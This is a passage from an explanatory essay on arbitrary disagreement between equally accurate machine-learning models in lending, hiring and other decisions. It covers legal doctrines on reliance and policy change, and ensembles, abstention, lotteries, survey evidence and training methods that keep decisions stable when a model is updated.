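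This result seems harsh, but a bank can often avoid it by inviting the drivers it refused to apply again under the new version. That removes the inequality without another round of refusals. Courts, by contrast, can rarely give back years in prison. The argument also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose one version of a prison's risk tool rates an inmate dangerous and an equally accurate one does not. If wrongly keeping someone in prison is much worse than wrongly releasing them, that is a reason to release the inmate, and only a very strong fairness concern would outweigh it.

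The direction of a disagreement can matter even when mistakes cost the same. Suppose that in 40 of the 80 disagreements the old version refuses and the new one accepts, and the new one is right 30 times. In the other 40 the old version accepts and the new one refuses, and the new one is right 20 times. On this evidence, the new version is better only at identifying people whom the old one wrongly refused. Under Perry's rule, the bank may depart from old refusals but should keep old acceptances. It would then make 30 mistakes in these 80 cases, the same number as if it used the new version throughout, but all 30 would be loans to people who default. Using the new version throughout would produce 10 such loans and 20 wrongful refusals. Keeping the old acceptances therefore loses the bank money but doesn't make its decisions less accurate.

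The rule is harder to justify when the same person applies twice. Suppose a woman gets a small loan in March, repays it early and applies again in June with an otherwise unchanged file. If the new version refuses her, the bank has treated two like cases differently, and the weak principle as worded covers her. But the visa example was persuasive because it compared two people, and here nobody has been treated better than she has. The bank also now knows that she repaid, and ignoring this evidence would be a more obvious fault than inconsistency. If the bank had learned nothing new about her, her best complaint would be that she made plans assuming it would accept her again.

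### Relying on an earlier decision

Perry distinguishes consistency between two cases from consistency with a commitment, such as a promise or a published policy. English courts enforce the second kind, under some conditions, through the doctrine of legitimate expectations. If Lord Brennan had promised to deduct only 10 percent, Hickey could have used the doctrine to challenge the 25 percent deduction.

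Perry suspects the doctrine rests on what it means to act rationally. A rational person reconsiders a plan only in special circumstances, such as when new evidence appears, and otherwise carries it out. By that standard, a bank could be justified in reversing a policy because of new repayment records, but not because of a new training seed.

A legitimate expectation does not guarantee a remedy. In the Gallaher case, the regulator had expressly told the companies that it would treat them equally, and the UK Supreme Court accepted that this gave them a legitimate expectation. But even if the regulator had failed to meet that expectation, this alone would not have entitled them to their money. The court gave most weight to TM Retail's expectation because the company said it had relied on the assurance when it gave up its chance to appeal. The other companies knew that someone else might win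 an appeal and took that risk.

American courts ask a federal agency to explain itself when it changes a policy. The leading case is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, had not punished broadcasters for isolated swear words, but then decided that even a single one could break its rules. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the change. It held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position and must have good reasons for the new policy, but does not have to prove that these are better than its reasons for the old one. The agency owes a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

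In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the department's decision to end a program, partly because the department had not considered whether people had legitimately relied on it. Since 2012 the program had let people who had come to the United States illegally as children apply for two-year protection from deportation, and about 700,000 had done so by the time the department decided to end it in 2017. The department did not have to make any particular concession to them, but it had to assess how strong their reliance was and weigh it against its reasons for the change.

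In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the court applied the same rule to two companies that wanted to sell flavored liquids for e-cigarettes. According to Howe in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*, the companies said the Food and Drug Administration had told them in guidance documents what their applications needed, then rejected the applications for lacking something else. A lower court agreed with the companies and called this a "regulatory switcheroo."

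The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling. Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* explains that a court first asks whether the agency changed course, and only then whether it gave a satisfactory reason. On three of the disputed points, including what scientific evidence the companies needed, the justices found the refusals consistent enough with the guidance. On a fourth, the agency had changed its position by calling the companies' plans for keeping the products away from young people "critical" and then not considering them. The agency replied that the plans would have made no difference, and the justices sent this question back to the lower court.

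The court also said that a belief about how an agency will probably use its discretion to enforce the law is not a serious reliance interest, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025).

### Advice that an update overturns

Suppose a bank refuses Priya in March and tells her that its model would have accepted her with $4,000 less credit card debt. She spends nine months paying off the $4,000 and applies again in December. The old version of the model would now accept her, but the bank is using a new version, which refuses her because she has been in her job for less than two years.

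A private bank does not have to follow the rules for public bodies, but those rules help show how strong her complaint is. The closest parallel is the e-cigarette companies' case, and their defeat suggests that her complaint would be legally weak. The bank's explanation described what would have changed one decision. Like the agency's guidance, it was not a promise, and it left the bank free to change its model. In The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025), the law professor Erika Lietzan argues that no company should expect the agency to be bound by its guidance, which is prominently marked as non-binding.

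Priya can fairly answer that she is not a company with experienced lawyers. She may not know that banks update their models or that an update can make a bank's advice worthless, but the bank knows both and could have told her in a sentence. Her case falls between Creel and Hellman's exception for broken promises and their more doubtful one for people who apply because of announced criteria. The bank told her personally what to change, and she changed it, but the bank made no promise.

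How much the bank owes her depends partly on how much she lost by following its advice. Paying off a credit card saves her interest whether or not she gets the loan. If she had turned down a better job because the bank told her to stay with her employer, the new refusal would leave her much worse off than if she had never asked. Someone who guessed what the bank wanted from friends' experiences has a weaker claim, just as the companies could not rely on their beliefs about how an agency would enforce the law.

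It also depends on why the model changed. If newer records show that people who have recently changed jobs often default, the bank has a reason that concerns Priya and can explain it to her. If the new version differs from the old one only because of its seed, she has lost nine months of effort to chance. In that case Perry's rule and her reliance both favor keeping the old decision, assuming the bank has already accepted someone with a file like hers. The American requirement to acknowledge a change would also help here. A bank that retrains its model may not know that job tenure now matters more, because nobody decided that it should. To find out, it would have to run both versions on the files of people it had advised and see whose advice no longer holds.

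The bank could also decide in advance how long its advice remains valid. It could tell refused applicants that anyone who meets the stated condition within a year will get the old version's decision, unless something else in their file has worsened. The advice would then be a commitment that applicants could safely rely on. Marmor's worry that expectations can't justify themselves would no longer apply, because the bank would have created the expectation on purpose.

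Such a guarantee costs little if the two versions are equally accurate, but it can be expensive if the new one is more accurate. Suppose eight people follow the bank's advice and reapply. The old version would accept them all, and the new version would refuse them all. If the new version is right about five of them, honoring the advice means making five loans that will go unpaid to avoid three wrongful refusals. It would also leave those five borrowers with debts they can't pay. The bank could instead offer all eight people smaller loans, or have an employee review their applications.

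## Choosing, averaging, abstaining or drawing lots

When two models disagree on a case, an organization can ask an employee to review the file, choose one of its models on purpose, take a vote among them, or draw lots. To compare these methods, suppose 1,000 people, half of whom could do the job, apply to an employer that can interview 500. The employer has trained ten models, each of which recommends 500 people and classifies 880 of the 1,000 correctly.

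| Models recommending an interview | Applicants | Could do the job |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 400 | 380 |
| 7 of 10 | 100 | 75 |
| 3 of 10 | 100 | 25 |
| 0 of 10 | 400 | 20 |

The models agree about 800 applicants and are right about 760 of them. They disagree about the other 200, and each model is right about only 120 of these. In total, each model rejects 60 people who could do the job and recommends 60 who could not.

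### Choosing one model on purpose

Developers often stop comparing models once they have found the most accurate one. Black and colleagues see a tie as an opportunity to select for another quality without losing accuracy. Suppose half of the applicants in each row of the table are women. Model A recommends 270 men and 230 women, while model B recommends 250 of each. If the employer picks model B, it closes the gap and still makes 120 mistakes. At least 20 men lose an interview and at least 20 women gain one. The employer could also pick the model that its staff find easiest to understand, or one that relies on things applicants can change.

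Black and colleagues warn against pursuing fairness indirectly. Removing a suspect input such as a zip code may leave the predictions unchanged, because a model can often make the same predictions from other inputs. A developer who wants to preserve a disparity could use this to find a model that appears fair. They therefore recommend that developers write down what behavior they want and why, and consider only models that behave that way. In their example, a lender requires accuracy above 95 percent, the use of recent banking activity only, and nearly equal approval rates for creditworthy people in each demographic group. The record should also state the developer's budget and data, so that outsiders can judge whether the search for a model was thorough.

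Black and colleagues (2022) described American law as giving lenders a legal reason to make such a search. The doctrine of disparate impact covers practices that disadvantage a protected group, even unintentionally. A lender could defend such a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, but not if a less discriminatory alternative would reasonably have met that need just as well. An equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups could be such an alternative. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that employers and housing providers may have a similar duty. A plaintiff can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, and in some cases courts have required the defendant to make a reasonable search for one. An employer that adopted model A without looking for alternatives could then be liable, even though no other model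 is more accurate.

A developer can always train another model, so it is hard to say how much searching is reasonable. If the employer tests 100 models on the same past applicants and keeps the one with the smallest gap, part of that model's advantage is probably luck, and the gap may be larger for new applicants. Jain and colleagues cite research in which models that looked less discriminatory in testing became more discriminatory in use.

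All the available models may also share a fault. Jain and colleagues simulated a hospital that can enroll 250 of 1,000 patients in a care program, using artificial records that closely mirror real ones. They counted patients as qualified if they would have at least one, two or three chronic illnesses the next year, depending on the run. For the case where about 320 patients qualified, they looked for the selection that treated Black and White patients most equally. Even in that selection, the Black patients who got a place had on average 12 to 19 percent more chronic illnesses than the White patients who did, depending on how the researchers generated the models. Every model gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients, so choosing among the models could not close the gap.

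A purposeful choice also leaves some arbitrariness. Suppose four of the employer's ten models recommend men and women equally. These four still disagree about many of the 200 disputed applicants, and equality between the sexes is no reason to prefer one of them over another. Black and colleagues accept this and propose that the developer then combine the remaining models or draw one at random. They distinguish a random choice, which somebody leaves to chance for a reason, from an arbitrary one, which nobody has considered.

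### Letting the models vote

An ensemble combines several models into one decision, most simply by majority vote. A majority vote of the employer's ten models selects the 400 undisputed applicants and the 100 whom seven models recommend. Of these 500 people, 455 could do the job, compared with 440 for any single model. The vote is correct about 910 applicants instead of 880, because the models' mistakes about disputed applicants partly cancel out.

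Voting also makes decisions less dependent on the seed, though not for every applicant. Suppose 70 percent of all the models the employer could train would recommend a certain applicant. A single newly trained model has a 30 percent chance of rejecting her. A majority vote of 11 new models has about an 8 percent chance of rejecting her, and a vote of 101 almost never would. But if exactly half of the possible models would recommend an applicant, her chance of being rejected stays at 50 percent however many of them vote.

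Long, Hsu and colleagues, in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, average the models' scores instead of counting votes. Each model estimates the probability of a positive outcome, and the ensemble's answer is yes if the average is at least 50 percent. They prove that ensembles built separately by the same process give increasingly similar scores as they grow. If two ensembles each average m models with equal weight, then for any one person

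probability that their scores differ by at least ν ≤ 4 × e^(−ν²m/2).

With 1,000 models in each ensemble, the chance of a difference of ten percentage points or more is at most 2.7 percent. With 30 models, the formula gives an upper limit above 100 percent, so it provides no guarantee.

In experiments, small ensembles worked much better than this guarantee suggests. Long and colleagues had found that adjusting models for fairness between groups can make predictions for some students nearly random. For the students whose scores varied most, ensembles of 30 adjusted models reduced the variation to the level of the unadjusted models on Brazilian exam data, and ensembles of 17 did so on American high-school data. The ensembles also kept the differences in error rates between groups small, although averaging fair models does not guarantee a fair result. The main drawback is having to train many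 models, which Long and colleagues expect to limit the method for large models.

### Leaving unclear cases undecided

A majority of 51 to 49 counts as much as a unanimous vote, so an ensemble can still make nearly arbitrary decisions. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the ensemble abstain. Their method has four steps:

1. Train 101 models on random samples of the training records.
2. Have every model make a prediction about the person.
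3. Calculate the self-consistency of these predictions.
4. If it reaches a chosen minimum, such as 0.75, give the majority's answer. Otherwise abstain.

With 101 models and a minimum of 0.75, at least 87 must agree for the ensemble to decide a case. With the employer's ten models, at least nine must agree, so the ensemble abstains on all 200 disputed applicants. It decides the other 800 and is correct on about 95 percent of them. Any single model would have been wrong on about 40 percent of the 200 disputed applicants.

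Cooper and colleagues got similar figures when they predicted incomes from census records. Single models were wrong about 17 percent of people overall. The ensemble was wrong about 8 percent of the people it decided, and the error rate was close to 40 percent for those it left undecided. But it abstained on 28.4 percent of men and 11.2 percent of women. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, the same minimum would leave almost half of the cases undecided.

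To reduce abstentions, they replaced each of the 101 models with an ensemble. The system then abstained on only 5.4 percent of men and 2.0 percent of women, but its error rate on the cases it decided rose to 14 percent. This happens because voting inside each ensemble turns moderate disagreement into near unanimity. An applicant whom 70 percent of models favor would win the vote in almost every large ensemble, so the system would no longer abstain. The evidence about that applicant would be no better, and in the employer's group a quarter of the people with seven recommendations could not do the job.

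The method also often reduced differences between groups. In the census task, the gap between men and women in the rate of false negatives fell from 6.3 to 4.1 percentage points with the simpler ensemble. On mortgage data from New York, however, the gap between Hispanic and other applicants grew from 0.7 to 1.1 points, and to 2.2 points with ensembles of ensembles. The rate fell for both groups, but it fell less for Hispanic applicants.

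Abstention is more practical for some tasks than for others. If hospitals required all 50 networks in Lockfisch and colleagues' medical experiments to agree, people would have to check only about 1 percent of blood-cell images with one network design, but half of the breast ultrasound images with another. A less strict rule would leave fewer images to check. No such rule detects mistakes that the models share, which affect 40 of the 800 undisputed applicants in the employer's group.

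### Who decides the open cases

If a system abstains on a loan application and nothing else happens, the applicant has in effect been refused, as Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*. Someone has to decide the cases a system abstains on, and in the census task men would wait more than women. Cooper and colleagues consider uneven abstention better than giving one group more arbitrary and less accurate predictions.

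A hiring manager who reviews the 200 disputed applications has to be right about more than 120 to do better than a single model, and about more than 150 to do better than the majority vote. That would be difficult using only the files the models have already processed. The manager has an advantage if they can get new evidence, for example by calling a former employer or setting a short work test. At an hour per applicant, this would take 200 hours, so the employer might do this only for applicants on whom the models split almost evenly.

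People are not reliably more consistent than models. In the Texas bail study, similar cases often got different decisions, especially when different magistrates heard them. If several managers share the disputed applications, an applicant's chances may depend on who reads the file instead of on a training seed. Managers can at least give reasons that others can question, which improves the process for the applicant even if it does not make the managers agree.

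### The same refusal everywhere

The majority vote seems clearly better than relying on one model, but only when a single employer is deciding. Creel and Hellman think an isolated arbitrary refusal usually wrongs nobody, but they object when the same model decides for a whole sector. They cite a 2021 report that more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same automated screening service, HireVue. If a shared model misjudges someone, applying to another company that uses it does not help. Creel and Hellman argue that excluding someone from most jobs or loans needs a justification because it severely limits what that person can do with their life. An arbitrary model provides no justification, and even a good model provides only a weak one, because its merit is that it serves the companies' own aims, which may not be enough to justify so much harm.

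Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to ten employers, each of which interviews 500.

| What the ten employers use | Capable people with no interview anywhere | Capable people interviewed by each employer |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 60 | 440 |
| One shared majority vote | 45 | 455 |
| Ten different models | 20 | 440 |

If the employers switch from one shared model to ten different ones, 40 more capable people get at least three interviews each, and each employer still interviews 440 capable people. Compared with ten different models, the shared vote lets each employer interview 15 more capable people, but it leaves more than twice as many capable people with no interview. Black and colleagues therefore recommend the majority vote for government agencies, which have a special duty to be consistent. They recommend that companies that hire or lend each draw their own model at random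 from the good ones.

Models bought from different companies may still misjudge the same people. Creel and Hellman expect this when the models are trained on the same data, and data are often scarce. They cite a finding that medical models in the United States were trained mostly on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested this and proposed a measure of homogenization:

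homogenization = share of people whom every decision-maker fails / share expected if the failures were unrelated.

A value of 1 means that people fail everywhere only as often as they would by chance. If ten employers each rejected half of the applicants independently, only about one person in 1,000 would get no interview. With one shared model, 500 in 1,000 get none and the measure is 512, compared with 400 and 410 for ten different models. The improvement looks small because most of the people whom every model rejects could not do the job. If only rejections of capable people count as failures, using ten different models instead of one reduces the measure by two-thirds. Bommasani and colleagues allow either definition, so anyone who uses the measure has to say which rejections count as failures.

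In one test, the researchers used census data to train models to predict three facts about Americans: whether they had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They trained the three models on data from the same people in one version and from different people in the other. They ran similar tests on German credit records. Accuracy was nearly the same either way, but sharing the data raised homogenization, with some exceptions. The researchers saw little of this effect when they compared racial groups, because the models failed the same individuals more than the same groups. An audit that checks only groups could therefore miss it.

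Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. For photographs of celebrities, the researchers were surprised to find that models built on a shared pretrained model were less homogeneous than models trained from scratch. They suggest that the much larger pretraining data kept the models from all learning the same quirks of the photographs. Employers who build on the same language model will therefore not necessarily reject the same people, and finding out whether they do would require comparing their decisions.

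### Drawing lots

Creel and Hellman propose drawing one of the good models at random for each decision. An applicant favored by three of the ten models then has a 30 percent chance of an interview at each employer, and only about a 3 percent chance of being turned down by all ten employers. About 21 capable people would get no interview anywhere, almost as few as if each employer used a different model.

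They expect employers to lose little or nothing by using the method. That is true compared with using one model, because each employer would still interview 440 capable people on average. But each would interview 15 fewer capable people than with the majority vote. An employer that knows how to combine its models might reasonably ask why it should accept this loss to address a problem that the whole sector creates.

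If an employer draws a model for each application, it can also treat two identical files differently, as the bank's branches treated Nina and Omar. Creel and Hellman answer that the employer still follows a single rule, and the draw is part of it. In Black and colleagues' version, each company draws a model once and uses it for everyone, which avoids the problem. With ten employers, this protects applicants as well on average as a separate draw for each application. Separate draws have an advantage when one organization makes most of the decisions, because there are few other employers whose models could differ.

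In 2024 Jain, Creel and Wilson argued more generally for randomizing decisions that use models to distribute scarce goods. Their argument draws on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. As they summarize it, people can have a claim to something because they need it, merit it or were promised it, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If 200 people have equal claims to 100 places, each should have an equal chance. Someone with a slightly weaker claim should have a slightly smaller chance, but a fixed cutoff gives that person none.

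They propose a partial lottery, in which the highest-scoring people get most of the places and people near the cutoff draw lots for the rest. The employer could interview the 400 undisputed applicants and hold a lottery among the 200 disputed ones for the other 100 interviews. If the disputed applicants' chances match the models' votes, at 70 and 30 percent, the employer interviews an average of 440 capable people. If their chances are equal, the average is 430.

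Jain and colleagues tried such a lottery in their simulated hospital, awarding a quarter of the places by chance. In three of the four settings they describe in most detail, the share of places that went to qualified patients was within one percentage point of the share without a lottery, and in the fourth it was about two points lower. The lottery spread places among more patients than most groups of equally good models did, though in one setting models built from different sets of facts spread them more widely.

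### Selections that no model finds

Jain and colleagues also doubt that equally good models offer enough variety. They use the term allocation multiplicity for the existence of many different selections that contain equally many qualified people. Suppose five of ten people get a place, and six of the ten are qualified. There are 15 ways to choose four qualified people and four ways to choose one unqualified person, which makes 60 equally good selections. For n people of whom n′ are qualified, and k places of which k′ go to qualified people, the number is

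C(n′, k′) × C(n − n′, k − k′),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. For the employer's 440 capable people and 60 others, this number has more than 150 digits. The ten models find ten of these selections.

In the hospital simulation with 250 places and about 320 qualified patients, between 10 and 30 percent of the qualified patients did not get a place under any of the good models. The percentage depended on how the models were generated, and some methods produced almost identical selections. Selections by two good models treated the same patient alike 95 to 99 percent of the time, compared with the 80 percent that would be expected for two selections drawn at random from all the equally good ones.

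The comparison shows how many qualified people the models overlook, but a hospital could not choose a different selection from the full set without knowing in advance which patients will become ill, which is what it needs the models to predict. The employer has the same problem with the 20 capable applicants whom all ten models reject, because it cannot tell them apart from the 380 who could not do the job. If it moved ten interviews from applicants with three recommendations to applicants with none, it would expect to interview two fewer capable people. Jain and colleagues accept that current data may not be enough to find the missing selections, and urge organizations to collect better data. That is probably the only remedy that would help these 20 applicants much, because voting, abstaining and drawing among the existing models would all leave them rejected.

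### What the public prefers

Meyer and colleagues asked 358 American adults, recruited through an online survey service, how organizations should handle such disagreements. Each participant read about one of eight uses of AI, including finding tumors, selecting taxpayers for audits, putting employees on probation and upgrading airline passengers. None concerned hiring or loans. After learning that a second, equally good model would make some different decisions, participants repeatedly chose between two ways of resolving the conflict. Some options had a small drawback, such as a $5 increase in ticket price.

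| When the two models disagree | How often participants chose it over the alternative |
|---|---|
| A human expert decides | 79.5% |
| A more complex model decides | about 60% |
| The person gets the better outcome | about 58% |
| The original model decides | about 42% |
| The person gets the worse outcome | about 33% |
| Chance decides | 27.9% |

Meyer and colleagues conclude that participants were strongly against both randomizing and keeping the original model. The evidence is weaker for keeping the original model, because its 42 percent is not far below the 50 percent that indifference would produce. Learning about the second model did not significantly change how fair participants considered the use of AI overall. They became slightly more doubtful about the AI's decisions and slightly more comfortable with its use.

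The preference for human experts is less informative than it looks, because participants read that the organization had checked the model by measuring how often it agreed with human experts. This made the experts the standard of a correct decision, so participants who accepted that standard had an obvious reason to let them decide. However, the list of options did not create the preference, since most participants had suggested human review in their own words before they saw the list.

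The survey also did not test the main argument for lotteries. Each participant considered only one organization, and none were told that a shared model might shut the same people out of a whole sector. Lotteries make little sense for finding tumors, where a further test could settle the question. Participants disliked chance less when the decision gave people something desirable, and several proposed it themselves for airline upgrades, which are scarce. Meyer and colleagues left out the option of choosing the fairest model because people disagree about what fairness requires, so the survey gives no evidence about purposeful selection.

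Public opinion should count most where several methods are defensible and the choice between them depends on what people value. An employer that decides by lottery needs applicants to accept the result, and many would probably resent it. Opinion should count less where it rests on a factual belief that someone can check. For example, most participants had no way of knowing whether a manager judges disputed applicants better than a majority vote does. A capable person whom every employer rejects also still has a complaint, even if most people dislike lotteries.

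Meyer and colleagues suggest letting an ensemble decide the clear cases and a person decide the few that remain, which combines two of the more popular options. For a single organization this seems sensible if the person can gather new evidence. The combination could also reduce exclusion across a sector, because managers at ten companies will not all make the same mistakes. If each manager recognized a capable applicant three times in four, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance of all ten rejecting that applicant would be less than one in a million. The real chance is higher because managers share prejudices, but not equally. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of American employers in which 21 percent of the firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias in interview decisions. Differences between decision-makers that are unfair to defendants in a single court can therefore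 help job seekers who apply to many companies.

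## Keeping decisions stable through an update

The bank's update corrected 50 mistakes per 1,000 applicants and caused 30 negative flips. Developers can prevent some of these flips by training the new version to resemble the old one, or by keeping both versions and combining their answers. The bank can also set rules for releasing updates that limit their effects on people.

With any of these methods, the number of corrections minus the number of negative flips equals the gain in correct answers, which is 20 for the bank. If a method prevents 20 of the 30 flips and leaves the new version's accuracy unchanged, corrections must fall from 50 to 30, so 20 old mistakes that the update would have fixed remain. The bank may still prefer this, since people rely on earlier decisions, but it can have fewer flips and keep all 50 corrections only if the new version becomes more accurate.

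### Training the new version to resemble the old one

Cormier and colleagues change the answers from which the new version learns. Suppose the outcome is 1 if a borrower repaid and −1 if they defaulted, and the old version gives each borrower a score between −1 and 1. The new version then trains on these labels:

label = α × old score + (1 − α) × outcome, if the old version was right

label = ε × outcome, if the old version was wrong.

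Both α and ε are between 0 and 1, and the main experiments set each to 0.5. For a borrower who repaid, an old score of 0.4 gives a label of 0.7, and an old score of −0.4 gives a label of 0.5. The second label still trains the new version to correct the old one's mistake, but less strongly than a label of 1 would.

Cormier and colleagues tested this on three datasets with three kinds of model. Churn fell by 14 to 46 percent across the nine combinations, and accuracy never changed by more than 0.4 percentage points. In one combination, the chance that checking 100 changed predictions would show the new version to be better rose from 42 to 87 percent. But in three of the nine, the ratio of corrections to negative flips fell, so the method suppressed a larger share of good changes than of bad ones.

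Developers can also prepare the first version for later updates. Cormier and colleagues trained it 30 times in a row on random variations of the data, each time pulling it toward the previous result. This preparation raised the average reduction in churn from about 25 to 28 percent. It has to happen before the first launch, so it can't help with a model already in use.

Distillation is simpler, because it treats every case the same way. The developer adds a penalty for departing from the old version's outputs:

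loss = (1 − s) × ℓ(outcome, new output) + s × ℓ(old output, new output).

The outcome is 1 or 0, the outputs are probabilities, and s is the weight on stability, from 0 to 1. The function ℓ measures how badly a probability h fits a target q, as ℓ(q, h) = −q log h − (1 − q) log(1 − h). Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, prove that this loss gives the best predictions possible under a limit on the average departure from the old outputs, if the model is flexible enough. For some value of s, the best output for each person is

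new output = (1 − s) × true probability + s × old output.

Suppose the bank accepts anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 50 percent. When the bank retrains its model freely, Leila's estimate rises from 40 to 70 percent because new records show that people like her usually repay. Ben's falls from 60 to 48 percent only because the training seed changed. The table uses the freely retrained model's output in place of the true probability, which nobody knows.

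| Applicant | Old version | Retrained freely | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 40% | 70% | 67% | 55% | 46% |
| Ben | 60% | 48% | 49% | 54% | 58% |

With a weight of 0.1 both decisions change, and with 0.8 neither does. With 0.5 the bank accepts both applicants, as it wants to. But distillation produces this result only because Leila's change is large and Ben's is small. If Ben's 48 percent had come from sound new evidence, the same weight would have preserved a wrong decision.

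Jiang and colleagues trained small models on 1,000 examples, added 1,000 more and retrained. For each method, they reported the lowest churn at which the new version was at least as accurate as one retrained freely. When the models predicted incomes from census data, distillation reduced churn from 6.3 to 4.4 percent. When they sorted small photographs into ten categories, distillation reduced it from 52 to 29 percent. Starting the new training run from the old version's weights reduced churn much less, and on many datasets the resulting model was less accurate than one retrained freely.

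The largest reduction in changed predictions, from 48 to 2 percent, was on a dataset of brain recordings. A model that changes only 2 percent of its predecessor's predictions can be at most two percentage points more accurate. This model was as accurate as the freely retrained one, so free retraining had reversed almost half of the predictions for a gain of at most two points. In such a case, perhaps a developer should not update at all.

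### Copying the old version where it was right

Distillation also copies the old version's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore give more weight to the cases that the old version got right. They add this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

penalty = Σᵢ (α + β × [old version right about i]) × distance(new output, old output).

The square bracket equals 1 if the old version was right and 0 otherwise. The table shows the effect in their test, where they trained the same small network twice on photographs.

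| Pull toward the old version | α | β | Errors | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Only where it was right | 0 | 1 | 31.5% | 5.3% |
| Equal everywhere | 1 | 0 | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| Everywhere, more where it was right | 1 | 5 | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Everywhere, far more where it was right | 1 | 20 | 33.6% | 6.9% |

Training the new version to copy only the old version's correct answers prevented few negative flips, the cases that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. Yan and colleagues explain that the new version has to learn the old one's behavior from all cases before it can reproduce the correct answers on new ones. The best method was to train it to match the old version on every case, with six times as much weight on those the old version got right. This prevented almost two-thirds of the flips, with a small increase in errors.

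The penalty reduces accuracy more when the new version would otherwise be much better than the old one. In one test, Yan and colleagues replaced a small network trained on part of the data with a larger one trained on all of it. The penalty reduced negative flips from 3.6 to 2.3 percent of images but raised the error rate from 23.8 to 28.6 percent, adding about four errors for every flip it prevented.

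Jiang and colleagues found that copying only correct answers can also distort the new version's estimates. Suppose 60 percent of a group of applicants repay, and the old version correctly gives each of them a 60 percent chance. If the new version copies this figure for those who repaid and learns the true outcome, 0, for those who defaulted, its average target is 0.6 × 60 = 36 percent, and it would refuse the whole group. Ordinary distillation would leave the estimate at 60 percent.

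They state that selective copying distorts estimates in this way unless the developer ignores the old version completely or its predictions are all certain. Under their formula, the distortion also disappears when the weight on the old score and the weight on the outcome in cases the old version got wrong add up to 1, as α and ε did in the main experiments of Cormier and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues included such settings in their tests, and selective copying still usually had higher churn than distillation, so the distortion can't fully explain the difference.

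Other training methods are designed for particular kinds of update or to use less compute. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* presents a method that protects the old categories when an update adds new ones, though the model may learn the new ones less well. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes training several new models and averaging their weights into one. This prevented negative flips as well as an ensemble did, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single ordinary model.

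### Combining the versions after training

A developer can also let the new version learn freely and keep the old one running beside it. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg call this accumulated model combination in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023). In its simplest form, the system uses the more confident version's answer. If the old version is 70 percent confident that an applicant should get a loan and the new one is 60 percent confident that they should not, the applicant gets the loan.

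This rule can't cause any negative flips beyond those the new version would cause by itself, because it only ever replaces a new answer with the old one. Adam and colleagues also prove that the rule is at least as accurate as the new version if both versions' confidence matches how often they are right. The better of their rules also requires the new version to have been more confident on average throughout its training, which favors answers it settled on early.

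The table shows negative flips as a share of all cases, with accuracy in brackets. The ensembles had up to seven models each.

| Data | Retrained freely | Distillation | Ensembles | Both versions, by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 6.4% (82.4%) | 4.4% (83.4%) | 2.2% (86.9%) | 2.0% (83.9%) |
| Census incomes | 2.8% (85.0%) | 1.3% (85.0%) | 1.3% (85.4%) | 0.7% (85.1%) |
| Film reviews | 6.4% (84.3%) | 5.0% (84.4%) | 3.2% (86.1%) | 2.2% (84.4%) |

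Adam and colleagues' method causes fewer negative flips than ensembles, but the ensembles were more accurate on all three datasets, by three percentage points on the photographs. Adam and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms ensembles, but a developer who cares about all of the system's errors, not only errors on cases the old version got right, might choose the ensemble. That option requires running many models, and the old version must have been an ensemble too.

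Keeping both versions works with any model already in use, but it doubles the computation needed for each decision. The experiments covered only one update. After a second update, the bank must either run three versions or drop the oldest, and dropping it could reverse decisions that depended on that version alone.

For language models, running two versions can be too expensive. Companies often adapt a large model to their own task by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. When the developer replaces the large model, the company has to train a new adapter. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) trains this new adapter further with help from both versions, after which only one model has to run. Wherever the model being trained predicts the next word correctly, the method pulls it toward the new version's output,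 and wherever it is wrong, toward the old version's.

| Update and task | Accuracy, ordinary adapter | Accuracy, compatible adapter | Flips, ordinary | Flips, compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1→2, completing descriptions | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5→2, completing descriptions | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5→2, school mathematics | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Phi 1→1.5, school mathematics | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

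The method prevented 40 percent of the flips in the Llama update, partly by making the model more accurate. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the new adapter may combine knowledge from both versions, as an ensemble does. The method helped little, or even did harm, when the old version was much worse than the new one. Phi 1, for example, had little worth preserving because it solved only 3.4 percent of the mathematics problems.

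Echterhoff and colleagues also want the new version to repeat the old one's mistakes when it can't correct them, because users may have learned to work around familiar errors. This makes sense for someone who knows that a chatbot summarizes badly and checks its summaries, but it doesn't help a loan applicant, who can't work around a wrongful refusal.

Sheng and Lu's system ranked questions by a warning signal, such as how differently the old and new versions rate the same words, and used the old version's answers for only the riskiest 10 percent. They tested this on three language model updates.

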